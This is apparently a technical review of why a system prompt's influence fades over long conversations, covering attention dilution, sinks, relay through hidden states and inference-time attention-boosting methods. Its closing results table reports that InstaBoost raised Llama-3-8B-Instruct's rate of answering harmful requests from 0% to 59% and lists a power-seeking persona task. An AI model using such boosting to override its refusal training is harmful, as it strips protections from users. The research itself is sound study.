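Suppose *K* is 20,000, *P* is 200 and *b* is 0. The prompt's share is then 0.9% after 2,000 tokens and 0.5% after 20,000. Without the sink, it would fall from 9% to 1%. The sink takes most of the prompt's attention from the start, but the remainder declines more slowly because a few thousand extra tokens are a small addition to *K*. A nearly flat curve can therefore come from a head that gives little attention to the prompt and most other text.

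Sinks can also form later in the context. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes tokens that behave normally up to a middle layer and then turn into sinks, including some more than a thousand tokens into the text. Each one would take a share of attention from all other tokens, including those in the prompt. These sinks are absent or very weak in small base models and became more prominent after extensive training on mathematics, so they may matter more for reasoning models than for the older chat models used in most attention measurements.

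Some newer models reduce the need for sinks with a gate, which scales a head's output depending on the current token. When a head has nothing to add, the gate can reduce its output to almost nothing. In the 15-billion-parameter comparison, a gate cut the first token's attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. If all other tokens gained in proportion, their shares would rise by a factor of about 1.8, but dilution would still shrink them from that higher level as the conversation grew. Gating also makes the prompt's attention share harder to interpret, because a head could give the prompt 90% of its weight and still contribute almost nothing if its gate were nearly closed.

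Rizwan and colleagues tested gating in models with about one million parameters and didn't reproduce its effect on sinks. That is weak evidence about models thousands of times larger. More usefully, they point out that the published sink measurements for gated attention stop at 128,000 tokens, and that the report on Kimi K3, an open-weight model with a million-token window, gives benchmark scores but no sink measurements.

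### Distance from the prompt

Many attention heads weight recent tokens more heavily, which lowers *b* as the prompt moves further away. The prompt's share then falls faster than it would from dilution alone. Models learn this recency bias in training. The first layer of Pythia-160m spread its attention almost evenly until about two billion training tokens, and was clearly biased toward recent text by about eight billion.

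The way a model encodes position can also make the share rise and fall. Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 use rotary position encoding, which splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, so the logit depends on the distance between the two tokens. Because the pairs rotate at different speeds, their contributions to the logit add up at some distances and partly cancel at others. This alone can change a prompt token's logit, and a change of only about 0.3 is enough to shift a small share by 30%.

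*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* suggests such cancellation as the cause of the 30% swings in Qwen2.5-0.5B but doesn't test it. Its experiments do make two other causes unlikely. A matching pattern in the first layer's hidden states remained when the sentences of the later text were in random order, so the structure of that text can't explain the pattern. The pattern also remained when all prompts began with the same token, which is evidence against a sink that differs from prompt to prompt.

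### Scaling the logits with length

Dilution happens because the number of competing tokens grows while the range of the logits stays the same. A developer can counteract it by enlarging the logits as the context grows. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) proposes multiplying them by *s* log *n*, where *n* is the number of tokens in the context and *s* is a number that each head learns. The dilution lemma then no longer applies, because the logits can grow without limit as the context does.

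Nakanishi got the logarithm from an experiment in which a model with 162 million parameters learned a separate multiplier for every context length up to 1,024 tokens. The learned values closely followed a logarithmic curve. This is good evidence that dilution is a real obstacle for language models, since the model learned to offset it.

Under this method, a token whose original logit exceeds all others by more than 1/*s* receives nearly all the attention as the context grows. If its lead is smaller, its share still shrinks, but more slowly than without the method. In the earlier example, a 200-token prompt with an advantage of 3 had a share of 67% after 2,000 tokens and 17% after 20,000. If the advantage instead grows in proportion to log *n*, starting from 3 at 2,000 tokens, the share after 20,000 tokens is 32%.

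However, Scalable-Softmax increases attention to whatever a head already gives more weight to, whether or not that is the system prompt. If a head gives more weight to recent messages, the prompt has a negative *b*, and its share of attention falls even faster with scaling than without it.

Nakanishi's models with Scalable-Softmax predicted text better than standard ones at lengths up to about ten times their training length, and could still retrieve key information reasonably accurately at that length. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) found that Scalable-Softmax helped models retrieve a passkey from longer contexts with almost every position encoding tested. When Nakanishi switched a model to Scalable-Softmax only after training, the model struggled with short contexts. Switching for the last eighth of training worked almost as well as using it from the start.

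Related methods are already in use. Chen et al. (2026), in *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers*, analyse a simplified model in which too little scaling makes all tokens alike and too much leaves each token attending only to itself. Logarithmic scaling falls at the boundary between these two outcomes, which they say justifies the scaling in Qwen models and in YaRN, a method for extending context windows. Meta also scales attention in Llama 4 when the model runs, according to a passage that eigenayoub quotes in notes on *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*.

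### Current open-weight models

Many recent models limit how many layers use full attention, mainly because the computation it requires grows quickly with length. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* catalogues the designs of open-weight models up to late November 2026. These designs fall into four broad groups, and dilution works differently in each.

| Design | Prompt's share in a long context | Examples |
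|---|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer | Falls through dilution in all layers | Granite 4.1 30B (64 layers) |
| Mostly sliding windows | Zero in the sliding-window layers, dilution in the rest | Gemma 4 31B (50 of 60 layers), Meta's 816-billion-parameter model (46 of 62) |
| Mostly linear attention | Undefined in the linear layers, dilution in the rest | Kimi K3 (69 of 93 layers), Qwen3.8 27B (48 of 64) |
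| Sparse attention | Depends on which tokens the model selects | Tencent Hy4, Mistral's trillion-parameter model |

In a sliding-window model, only a few layers, the full-attention ones, can read a distant system prompt directly. Gemma 4 31B has ten of them. The windows in the other layers are often short. Raschka lists 128 tokens for some of Xiaomi's MiMo models and 2,048 for a 535-billion-parameter model from the Marin project. A system prompt can therefore fall outside most layers' windows during the first reply. The sliding-window layers can still use what the full-attention layers retrieve, because that information stays in the hidden states. In several of these models, including Meta's, the full-attention layers have no position encoding, so the rotary effect can't affect the prompt's share of attention there.

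A linear attention layer has no softmax. It keeps a fixed-size summary of the text so far and updates it at every token, rather than comparing each query with every earlier key. In Kimi K3, each part of the summary also has its own decay rate, which depends on the input. If one part kept 99.9% of its content at each step, 14% of what it took from the prompt would remain after 2,000 tokens and practically nothing after 20,000, a much faster loss than dilution would cause. A part with no decay could keep the prompt information indefinitely.

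Developers disagree about whether linear attention is good enough for conversations. Raschka reports in *Beyond Standard LLMs* that one team returned to regular attention because linear attention seemed fine with ordinary prompts but was inaccurate in reasoning and multi-turn tasks. Kimi K3 and the Qwen models keep some full-attention layers alongside the linear ones, so they can still attend directly to the instructions.

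Sparse attention limits dilution. In Tencent Hy4 and Mistral's model, a small component called an indexer selects up to 2,048 earlier tokens for each query, and the softmax runs only over those. If the selection includes a whole 200-token prompt and all logits are equal, the prompt's share is about 10%, whether the context holds ten thousand tokens or a million. The risk is that the indexer stops selecting the prompt, which would reduce its share to zero. Developers could check for this by logging how often the indexer selects the prompt's tokens.

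## What remains of the prompt in the model's internal state

The model can retain the prompt's content even when the prompt attention share is low, because later tokens can store it. If the prompt asks for answers in French and the first reply is in French, the hidden states of that reply may record that the conversation calls for French. A token 20,000 positions later can get this information by attending to the reply.

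A token can get information from the prompt directly, by attending to the prompt's own tokens, or by relay, by attending to later tokens whose representations already carry information from the prompt. The prompt attention share measures only the direct path.

### Evidence that later tokens store the prompt

The software that runs a model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Researchers can edit this cache to change one token's contribution without changing the others. In *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, Li (2026; not the Li of the drift benchmark) used a short context with a rule that allows cancelling an order only while it is pending, followed by the order's status. Li replaced the stored keys and values of the status with those for a different status and left the rest of the cache unchanged. The models still decided by the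 old status. When Li also recomputed everything after the status, the decision changed. The status's own keys and values had almost no effect in three of the four model families, and accounted for about 14% of the decision in Mistral.

In another test, Li kept the status fixed and changed one token of the rule so that the correct decision flipped. Copying the stored states of the later tokens from one run to the other flipped the decision completely, while copying the changed token's state did not move it at all. The later tokens therefore held a conclusion already computed from the rule. Copying eight of them recovered 74% to 79% of the decision, and the conclusion was stored mostly at punctuation and line breaks. However, when an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model reasoned in writing before it decided, replacing only the status changed the decision. Models can evidently use the original text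 again when they reason step by step.

In *Positions Are Not Facts*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of facts followed by updates, then hid the outdated facts and asked about the situation before the updates. Qwen3-32B answered 97% of these questions correctly with everything visible and 82% with the old facts hidden. When the researchers also rebuilt the states of the later tokens without the old facts, accuracy dropped to 45%. Across three models, rebuilding lowered accuracy by 20 to 41 points. Moving the later states to new positions without rebuilding them changed accuracy by about one point at most, so the loss came from what the states contained.

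Information can also pass through one summary to a later one that has no access to the original text. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to summarise each block of their reasoning and then stop attending to the block. They planted a random five-digit code in one block and trained a small network to read it from the stored states of later summaries. The second summary after the code had no access to that block, only to an earlier summary that did. The network still recovered 27% of the digits in an 8-billion-parameter model and 23% in a 32-billion-parameter one, against 10% by chance. The relayed information also helped performance, as the smaller model solved 66% of a set of competition problems, but only 51% when the researchers recomputed the states of the same summaries without the blocks.

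These experiments are good evidence that relay happens in trained models. But none of them tracks an instruction through a long conversation, so they can't show how long a relayed system prompt lasts.

### How relay adds up over layers

The effect of relay is easy to calculate if every head attends evenly to all tokens so far and each layer passes on only what its heads retrieve. For this case, *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives how much each position contributes to the last token after *H* layers. If *x* is the position as a fraction of the context, the contribution is

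$$\rho_H(x)=\frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

With one layer, every position counts the same. With more layers, early positions count for more, because more tokens come after them and can pass their content on. A 200-token prompt in a context of 20,000 tokens contributes 1% after one layer, 5.6% after two, 16% after three and 32% after four. In a context of two million tokens, the same prompt contributes only 1.8% after four layers, so relay slows the prompt's decline but doesn't stop it.

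Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that if the context length stays fixed and the number of layers grows, all the influence eventually moves to the first token. A deployed model has a fixed number of layers and a growing context, so the two-million-token calculation is closer to a long conversation than this result, which may look like the opposite of forgetting.

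Both results ignore that layers add to hidden states instead of replacing them. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this when accumulating attention over layers, and compares the result with the measured influence of input tokens in 30 combinations of model and dataset. The error was about 85% lower than with accumulated attention alone. The prompt's total influence can therefore be estimated from attention weights, but only by following the indirect paths and knowing how much each layer adds.

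### The prompt offset

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* avoids this estimate by comparing hidden states directly. The researcher runs the model twice, with two different prompts and the same text after each. At a token *t* positions into that text, the prompt offset in layer *l* is the difference between the two hidden states:

$$\Delta_l(t)=h'_l(t)-h_l(t)$$

The text has to be the same because a model that wrote its own continuation after each prompt would soon be processing different words. Its hidden states would then differ because of those words, whether or not anything else remained of the prompts. With identical text, any difference must come from the prompts, by the direct path or by relay. (The title refers to a result in physics that a black hole retains almost nothing about the matter that formed it.)

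The study used three Pythia models, with 160 million, 410 million and one billion parameters, and two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion. None had chat training. The main experiments used four kinds of sentence pairs, with 100 pairs of each kind: sentences that differ in one word, paraphrases, English sentences with their French translations, and unrelated sentences. Each pair came with eight Wikipedia passages. The study averaged the offset over the passages before measuring its size, to isolate the part of the prompt's trace that doesn't depend on the text that follows.

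The offset shrank roughly as a power law, in proportion to *t*^(−α), where α is the decay exponent. From token 16 to token 1,024, the distance *t* grows 64-fold. With an exponent of 1, the offset also shrinks 64-fold, as it would if it followed the prompt's share of evenly spread attention. With an exponent of 0.6 it shrinks about 12-fold, and with 0.36 only 4.5-fold.

| Model | Untrained, first layer | Untrained, last layer measured | Trained, first layer | Trained, last layer measured |
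|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | not measured | not measured | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Beyond the first few layers, the exponents were about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models and 0.2 to 0.5 in untrained ones. Training therefore made the models lose the prompt faster, which is surprising because an untrained network has random weights and can't use a prompt. After 512 tokens, a one-character change still left a detectable trace in an untrained Qwen model but not in the trained one.

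Prompts that differed more produced a larger offset, but it faded at nearly the same rate. In the last measured layer of the trained Pythia-160M, the decay exponent was 0.70 for unrelated sentences and 0.69 for sentences that differed by one word. The offset between paraphrases faded a little more slowly, with an exponent of 0.59.

Some of this decay occurs because the trace changes form, not because it is lost. If the offset points in a different direction for each Wikipedia passage, the average over passages shrinks even when the individual offsets don't. When the study measured the size of each offset before averaging, the decay exponents in layers 6 to 11 of Pythia-160M were 0.52 to 0.57, compared with 0.58 to 0.67 when it averaged first. So a little more of the prompt survives than the main figures imply, mixed with the content of the later text.

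The longest passages had 2,048 tokens. Over the last doubling, the exponent in Qwen2.5-0.5B fell to between 0.23 and 0.57, depending on the layer. Extrapolating any of these curves to 100,000 tokens would be risky.

### The no-hair theorem

The study also proves that the offset must eventually vanish. For a model with *L* layers and prompts of at most *P* tokens, the size of the offset after the last layer, δ, satisfies

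$$\delta_L(t)\le C_L\,\frac{P\,(L+\ln t)^{L-1}}{t}$$

where *C* depends on the model but not on *t* or *P*. Since any power of a logarithm grows more slowly than *t*, the right-hand side goes to zero.

The proof goes layer by layer. Before the first layer, the later tokens have the same embeddings in both runs, so the offset is zero. In the first layer, an offset can come only from the direct path, which the dilution lemma limits to a multiple of *P*/*t*. In the second layer, a token also attends to earlier tokens that already have an offset. If the offset at position *j* is *P*/*j*, the average over the first *t* tokens is about *P* ln *t*/*t*, so relay contributes one factor of ln *t*, and each further layer can add another.

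The theorem has the same requirements as the dilution lemma, and also assumes that the hidden states never come too close to zero before the model rescales them, because rescaling a tiny vector would magnify a tiny difference. In the study's tests on passages of up to 1,024 tokens, this assumption held everywhere, with the narrowest margin in the first layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B.

At the lengths in the experiments, the bound is too large to predict anything. Its constant contains the same exponential of the logit range that makes the dilution lemma so loose in trained models, and can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Even if the constant were 1, the logarithmic term would make the bound, (*L* + ln *t*)^(*L*−1)/*t*, about 10¹¹ for a 12-layer model at 1,024 tokens. The measured exponents below 1 therefore neither confirm nor contradict the theorem.

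For untrained networks, the study uses a simplified model with even attention and one adjustable strength per layer. The model closely reproduces the decay curves of the untrained Pythia-1B in all fifteen layers measured, and its exact solution shows that no proof could remove the logarithms from the theorem. There is no comparable model for trained networks, so their exponents are only measurements.

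The theorem implies that, given the same preceding text, the next-token probabilities under the two prompts must become more and more alike, which is why the title includes the word "conditional". This result doesn't cover what happens when the prompt has already influenced that text. It also doesn't rule out small influences on each token that add up over a long reply, because the sum of the bounds over all tokens is infinite.

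### Direct path and relay during training

To find out why training would speed up forgetting, the study examined Pythia-160M at several points in training. At each point, it split what each attention layer adds to the offset into the part read from prompt tokens and the part read from later tokens.

In the untrained network, relay accounted for 73% of the squared offset near token 1,024 in layer 2 and 97% in layer 11. The relayed part barely faded in the deep layers, with an exponent of 0.01 in layer 11, whereas the direct part had an exponent of about 0.7. An untrained network spreads its attention almost evenly, so every later token takes in a little of the prompt and passes it on. After training, relay accounted for 41% in layer 2 and 50% to 56% in the deeper layers measured.

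In the trained model, the relay share of about one half is not a reliable estimate of how much of the surviving trace depends on relay, because the direct and relayed parts partly cancel. In layers 6 to 11, the direct part had an exponent of about 0.4 and the relayed part about 0.2, but their sum had an exponent of about 0.6. A sum can shrink faster than both of its parts if they point in opposite directions. For example, if the parts go from 10 and −4 to 4 and −3, the sum falls from 6 to 1, a sixfold drop, though neither part shrank by more than a factor of 2.5. Some of this cancellation is an artefact of the split, since any attention weight that leaves the prompt has to go to other tokens.

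The exponent in layer 11 rose from 0.41 after 128 training steps to 0.52 after 256 and 0.68 after 512, close to its final value. This rise happened between roughly 0.3 and 1 billion training tokens, within the first 0.4% of training. Attention in the deeper layers became much less even over the same steps. Attention sinks and the first layer's preference for recent text both formed later, so neither can have started the forgetting.

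Li, Zhou and Kontonis found relay in trained models, but training weakens it here. I think the results differ mostly because the information available to relay was different.

The rules and facts in those experiments were relevant to the model's task, while the prompts here were ordinary sentences followed by unrelated Wikipedia text, so carrying them forward would have helped a trained model little. A system prompt that matters to every reply might be carried forward much better. Nobody has measured the offset for an instruction in a chat model, and the study does not settle whether chat training changes the rate of forgetting.

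### Cancelling dilution

To test whether dilution causes the decay, the study cancelled it. When a later token computed its attention, the researcher added a bonus to the logits of the prompt tokens, except the very first token:

$$\text{bonus}=s\,\ln\frac{n}{P}$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens so far and *s* sets the strength of the bonus. At full strength (*s* = 1), a 200-token prompt gets a bonus of 2.3 in a context of 2,000 tokens and 4.6 in one of 20,000. In a head that would otherwise attend evenly to all tokens, this bonus keeps the prompt's share of attention at about one half, however long the text becomes.

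In the untrained Pythia-160M, the full bonus cut the exponent in layer 11 from 0.35 to 0.06, so the offset almost stopped shrinking. In the trained model, the exponents fell to between 0.11 and 0.29, depending on the layer. Fitting a separate bonus for each head made the offset grow with distance, but it also raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by at least 140%. Because the model was so damaged, this result is weak evidence about how the normal model works.

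The study therefore included a placebo, which gave the same bonus to an equally long stretch of text just after the prompt.

| Bonus in trained Pythia-160M | Exponent, layer 6 | Exponent, layer 11 | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.65 | – |
| Half strength, on the prompt | 0.31 | 0.48 | 2.6% |
| Half strength, on later text | 0.48 | 0.63 | 1.3% |
| Full strength, on the prompt | 0.11 | 0.25 | 16.1% |
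| Full strength, on later text | 0.34 | 0.53 | 10.3% |

Boosting the prompt slowed the decay much more than the placebo did, so the effect isn't just a by-product of disturbing the network. But at full strength, the placebo had about half the effect of the real bonus in layer 6. The study attributes this to the placebo tokens coming right after the prompt and having already absorbed some of it, which would make the placebo a small demonstration of relay in a trained model. A cleaner placebo would boost a passage placed before the prompt, since those tokens can't contain anything from it.

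The increase in perplexity probably also depends on the text. Attending to an irrelevant sentence can only worsen the prediction of a Wikipedia article. In a small preliminary run, the full bonus raised perplexity by 14% on human-written text and by 8% on text the model had generated from the prompt.

The experiment shows that dilution is necessary for most of the forgetting measured in these networks, because the decay largely disappears without it. The exponents that remain in the trained model may have other causes, such as a growing preference for recent text. The experiment doesn't show that dilution alone would produce the trained model's decay. The evidence for that comes from untrained networks, where nearly even attention is enough to produce decay. Since the prompts weren't instructions, a larger offset doesn't imply better obedience, which has to be tested separately.

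### What survives in the generated text

In actual use, the model writes the text that follows the prompt, so the prompt can also persist through its effect on that text. The study tested this by letting Qwen2.5-0.5B and Pythia-160M write freely after pairs of prompts. It then used a simple classifier to predict, from word counts in a short window of the output, which prompt in the pair had preceded it.

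After 512 tokens, the classifier could still identify the language of the prompt with 81% accuracy for Qwen and 84% for Pythia, compared with 50% for guessing. It could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a difference in genre. These results come from three scenes, with 32 texts per prompt. Counting words in a window of 32 tokens (8 for Pythia) would miss subtler traces of style or content.

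A French prompt seems to keep the output French because it makes the first words French, and the model then continues a French text. The hidden states don't seem to retain the language especially well. When the same text followed both prompts, the difference between an English and a French prompt faded about as fast as a one-word change. The output can also switch language by chance, as between 4 and 11 of the 32 Qwen texts did in each scene, mostly to Chinese.

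By the same logic, each reply would reinforce a system prompt that shapes every sentence, such as an instruction to write in verse. But an instruction to refuse a rare kind of request doesn't affect the text of the conversation until such a request arrives, so the model then has to rely on the direct path or on whatever its hidden states have relayed.

In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) measured how a prompt's effect on the output fades when the text is fixed. They had Llama-3.1-8B write poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals, then recomputed the probability of each token after different prompts. One reworded the request for a poem, and another presented the poem and asked for a rating. The rating prompt changed the probabilities by 3.4 percentage points on average, compared with 1.0 for the rewording.

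The effect of the rating prompt was largest at the start and, according to the researchers' fitted curve, fell from about 4 points at token 10 to 2 points at token 100. They assumed an exponential decline, in which each new token removes a constant fraction of the remaining effect, whereas dilution would suggest a power law. A hundred tokens are too few to tell which is right or whether the effect would eventually disappear. Estimates of where it would level off ranged from zero to 1.7 points.

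Marklová and colleagues repeated the test with four other models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In all four, the effect of asking for a rating began high and declined. In Mistral-7B-Instruct and EuroLLM-9B, it approached the effect of a mere rewording, as in Llama, but in gemma-2-9b-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it stayed clearly larger. Gemma and Qwen have had instruction training, while Llama and EuroLLM-9B have not. But Mistral has had it too and did not keep the gap, so this is only a hint that instruction training helps a model retain the effect of its prompt.

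## Raising attention to the prompt while the model runs

If a system prompt loses influence because its share of attention shrinks, raising that share should restore some of the influence. Attention boosting raises it while the model runs, without retraining. In small models, adding a bonus to the prompt's attention logits preserved more of the prompt in the hidden states, but the prompts in that experiment were ordinary sentences with no instructions to follow. Several groups have tested boosting on actual instructions, mostly in single exchanges or short conversations.

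### Split-softmax

Li and colleagues designed split-softmax to counter the attention decay they had measured. It changes every attention operation as follows.

1. The head computes its attention weights as usual.
2. The software adds up the weights on the system-prompt tokens, which gives the prompt attention share π.
3. It raises π to the power *k*, a number between 0 and 1 that the operator chooses.
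4. It rescales the weights on the prompt tokens so that they add up to π^*k*, and all other weights so that they add up to 1 − π^*k*.
5. The head uses the new weights to average the values.

In symbols, the new weight of token *i* is

$$\alpha'_{t,i}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\pi(t)^k}{\pi(t)}\,\alpha_{t,i} & \text{if } i \text{ is in the system prompt}\\[2ex]\dfrac{1-\pi(t)^k}{1-\pi(t)}\,\alpha_{t,i} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

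Setting *k* to 1 changes nothing, and smaller values give a stronger boost. With *k* = 0.8, a share of 5% becomes 9.1% and a share of 0.5% becomes 1.4%. The smaller share grows by a larger factor (2.9 rather than 1.8), so the boost becomes stronger as the prompt loses attention.

However, the boost only slows the decay. If the share falls as *c*/*t*, the boosted share is (*c*/*t*)^*k*, which falls as *t*^(−*k*). With *k* = 0.8, a tenfold increase in *t* divides the share by 6.3 instead of 10, and the share still approaches zero. These figures apply to each attention operation in isolation. In a real model, the boost in one layer changes the hidden states that the next layer uses to compute its queries and keys, so the final share could be higher or lower.

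Li and colleagues designed split-softmax to keep the ratios of attention among the prompt's tokens unchanged, so that it would disturb attention as little as possible. But their formula counts the first token as part of the prompt, so if that token is an attention sink, much of the boost may go to it instead of the instructions. Suppose the sink receives 9% of the attention and the rest of the prompt 1%. With *k* = 0.8, the total rises from 10% to 15.8%, but the instructions get only 1.6%. If the formula left out the first token, they would get 2.5%.

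### Split-softmax against guidance and repetition

Li and colleagues compared split-softmax with two other methods. One inserts the system prompt again before each user message with some probability. The other is classifier-free guidance, which Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, took from image generation and applied to language models. It runs the model twice for every token, once with the system prompt and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

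$$\log \hat p(w)=\log p_{\text{without}}(w)+g\,\bigl(\log p_{\text{with}}(w)-\log p_{\text{without}}(w)\bigr)$$

Here *w* is a possible next token and *g* is the strength. At *g* = 1, the result is the model's normal output with the system prompt. Suppose only a French and an English word compete. The odds of the French word are 1 to 4 without the prompt and 2 to 1 with it, so the prompt multiplies the odds by 8. Guidance with *g* = 1.5 multiplies the odds without the prompt by 8^1.5, or about 23, which raises the probability of the French word from 67% to 85%.

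All three methods can damage the model's other abilities, and a stronger setting usually does more damage. Li and colleagues therefore varied the strength of each method and compared settings that caused a similar loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. They asked the MMLU questions partway through a conversation. The model was LLaMA2-70B-chat, and the conversations had eight rounds. To save computation, they used one system prompt from each of their five categories, which gives 20 ordered pairs of agent and user prompts.

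Averaged over the rounds, split-softmax kept the model at least as close to its instructions as the other methods did for the same loss on MMLU, but the ranking changed during the conversation. Guidance worked very well in the first round but poorly in extended conversations. Split-softmax did better than repetition in the early rounds but worse in the late ones.

The late rounds matter most for instruction drift, so the average makes split-softmax look better than it should. Repetition probably did better in those rounds because it adds instruction tokens as the conversation grows. If every round adds 1,000 tokens of conversation and another copy of a 200-token prompt, instructions always make up about a sixth of the text. With split-softmax, the prompt appears only once, so its share of the text keeps falling.

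Guidance may also fade over a long conversation, because it multiplies the difference that the prompt makes to the next token, given the conversation so far, and that difference tends to shrink as text accumulates. If the prompt only doubles the odds of the French word late in a conversation, from 1:4 to 1:2, guidance with *g* = 1.5 raises the word's probability from 33% to just 41%.

The comparison covers only five system prompts and one model. MMLU is also a narrow measure of damage, because a model could keep its score on multiple-choice questions while ignoring half of what the user asked or repeatedly mentioning its instructions. Both problems appeared in later tests of attention boosting.

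### Other methods on one scale

Most other boosting methods multiply the attention weights of the chosen tokens by some factor *m* and rescale all weights to add up to 1. Adding a bonus of ln *m* to the tokens' logits has exactly the same effect, as Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*. The new share is

$$\pi'=\frac{m\pi}{m\pi+1-\pi}$$

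The methods differ in how they choose *m* and in which heads they change.

PASTA, which Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, multiplies the attention weights of all tokens outside the chosen passage by 0.01, which after rescaling is the same as *m* = 100. This would raise a head's attention to the passage from 5% to 84%. PASTA steers only selected heads. To find them, Zhang and colleagues steered one head at a time on examples from several tasks and kept the heads that ranked near the top in every task. In LLaMA-7B, steering 50 to 100 of the 1,024 heads worked best. If every head started at 5% and PASTA steered 75 of them, the passage's average share of attention across all heads would be 10.8%.

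SpotLight, from *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025), changes all heads but only when the share is below a target *T*. It then uses *m* = *T*/π. One might expect the new share to be exactly *T*, but the derivation in the paper's appendix gives

$$\pi'=\frac{T}{1+T-\pi}$$

With a target of 10%, SpotLight raises a share of 5% to 9.5%. It doubles the prompt's weight from 0.05 to 0.10, but this also raises the total from 1 to 1.05, so the share after rescaling is 0.10/1.05. The new share always lies between *T*/(1 + *T*) and *T*, or between 9.1% and 10% for this target. SpotLight therefore falls slightly short of its target, but unlike split-softmax, it stops attention decay in any head that can attend to the prompt.

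In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) introduce InstaBoost, which uses the same *m* in every head and at every token. They tried values from 1 to 20. An *m* of 10 raises a 5% share of attention to 34%.

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* uses the length-dependent bonus *s* ln(*n*/*P*) from its hidden-state experiment, where *n* is the number of tokens so far, *P* is the prompt length and *s* is the strength. In a head with even attention, π is *P*/*n*, so the factor *m* is π^(−*s*). When π is small, the bonus has almost the same effect as split-softmax with *k* = 1 − *s*, except that the bonus leaves out the first token.

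The table applies each method to a head whose attention to the prompt falls through dilution alone.

| Method | Setting | 5% becomes | 0.5% becomes | Decay in a long context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-softmax | *k* = 0.8 | 9.1% | 1.4% | Slower, as *t*^(−0.8) |
| PASTA, steered heads | *m* = 100 | 84% | 33% | As 1/*t*, from a higher level |
| SpotLight | *T* = 10% | 9.5% | 9.1% | Stops at 9.1% |
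| InstaBoost | *m* = 10 | 34% | 4.8% | As 1/*t*, from a higher level |
| Length-dependent bonus | *s* = 0.5 | 19% | 6.6% | Slower, as *t*^(−0.5) |

The table shows that a boost that looks strong in a short test can become weak in a long conversation. InstaBoost raises the 5% share far more than SpotLight does, but raises the 0.5% share less. The table can't show which method is best, because the settings differ in strength.

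The two papers that compared which heads to steer have conflicting results. Zhang and colleagues found that steering all heads worked worse than steering selected ones. Venkateswaran and Contractor found that steering every head in every layer worked best, while steering one head or all heads in a single layer often made the model worse than no steering. The strength of the boost could explain the difference. A 100-fold boost in every head would leave little attention for the user's message anywhere in the model, whereas a 10% target leaves about 90% for other text.

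The strength of the boost may also explain why a variant of SpotLight became much worse at high targets in *Spotlight Your Instructions*. The variant scales the finished attention weights to match the target. Venkateswaran and Contractor attribute its worse results to sharp changes in how attention is distributed, but it also boosts attention more than SpotLight does at the same nominal target. For example, when the target is 50% and the original share is 5%, SpotLight reaches only 34%.

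### A theory of competing rules

Guardieiro and colleagues also offer a theory of why boosting works and when it should fail. They model a transformer layer as applying rules of the form "if A holds, add B", some from the instruction and others from the rest of the text. At each step, attention goes almost entirely to the rules whose conditions hold, and the layer adds up their conclusions, weighted by attention.

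Suppose that *a* instruction rules and *c* competing rules apply. Without a boost, each gets the same attention. A boost gives every instruction rule *m* times as much attention as a competing rule. To erase a fact or force a false one at that step, the competing text then needs a signal stronger by a factor of

$$\frac{ma+c}{a+c}$$

With *m* = 10, this factor is 5.5 for one instruction rule and one competing rule, but only 1.09 for one instruction rule and 99 competing rules. Each intermediate result counts as a rule in this model, so the number of competing rules grows by at least one at every step. A constant boost should therefore protect an instruction less and less as the output gets longer, as the dilution formula also predicts.

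The theory also predicts the main side effect, which is that the model follows the instruction but neglects the user's question. Many competing rules come from the question and are needed to answer it, and an overly strong boost leaves them too little attention for their conclusions to have an effect.

Guardieiro and colleagues tested these predictions on a small model trained on logic puzzles. As the boost increased, an adversarial ending had to be repeated more times before the model failed to retain a fact or apply a rule. Accuracy on ordinary puzzles fell only from 99.6% to 99.3%. These results support the theory for a model trained to apply explicit rules, but they are weaker evidence about chat models, whose instructions often concern tone or judgement and don't break down neatly into such rules.

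### Results in single exchanges

Zhang and colleagues tested PASTA on four tasks, such as answering in JSON, a structured data format, and replacing "he" and "she" with "they". LLaMA-7B's average score was 67 with an ordinary prompt and 73 when the prompt also contained three worked examples. PASTA raised it to 95, or to 86 when the researchers chose the heads without using the task being tested. Putting asterisks around the important text lowered the score to 49, so the 2023 model didn't benefit from ordinary emphasis. PASTA's gains on the two instruction tasks are evidence that boosting can help a model follow an instruction, but the instruction in those tasks came at the end of the input, not in a system prompt far back in the context.

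The InstaBoost paper used 15 tasks, mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each combined a short instruction with one question or request.

| Task type | Instruction only | PASTA | SpotLight | InstaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking power or wealth | 86% | 89% | 79% | 93% |
| Expressing an emotion | 69% | 82% | 93% | 88% |
| Answering harmful requests | 0% | 0% | 3% | 59% |
| Question answering | 63% | 56% | 58% | 63% |
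| Avoiding toxic text | 64% | 58% | 58% | 62% |

InstaBoost helped most when the instruction asked for a persona, an emotion, or a behaviour that the model had learned to refuse. It didn't help with question answering or toxicity, where a model may already attend enough to the instruction but lack the ability to do better.

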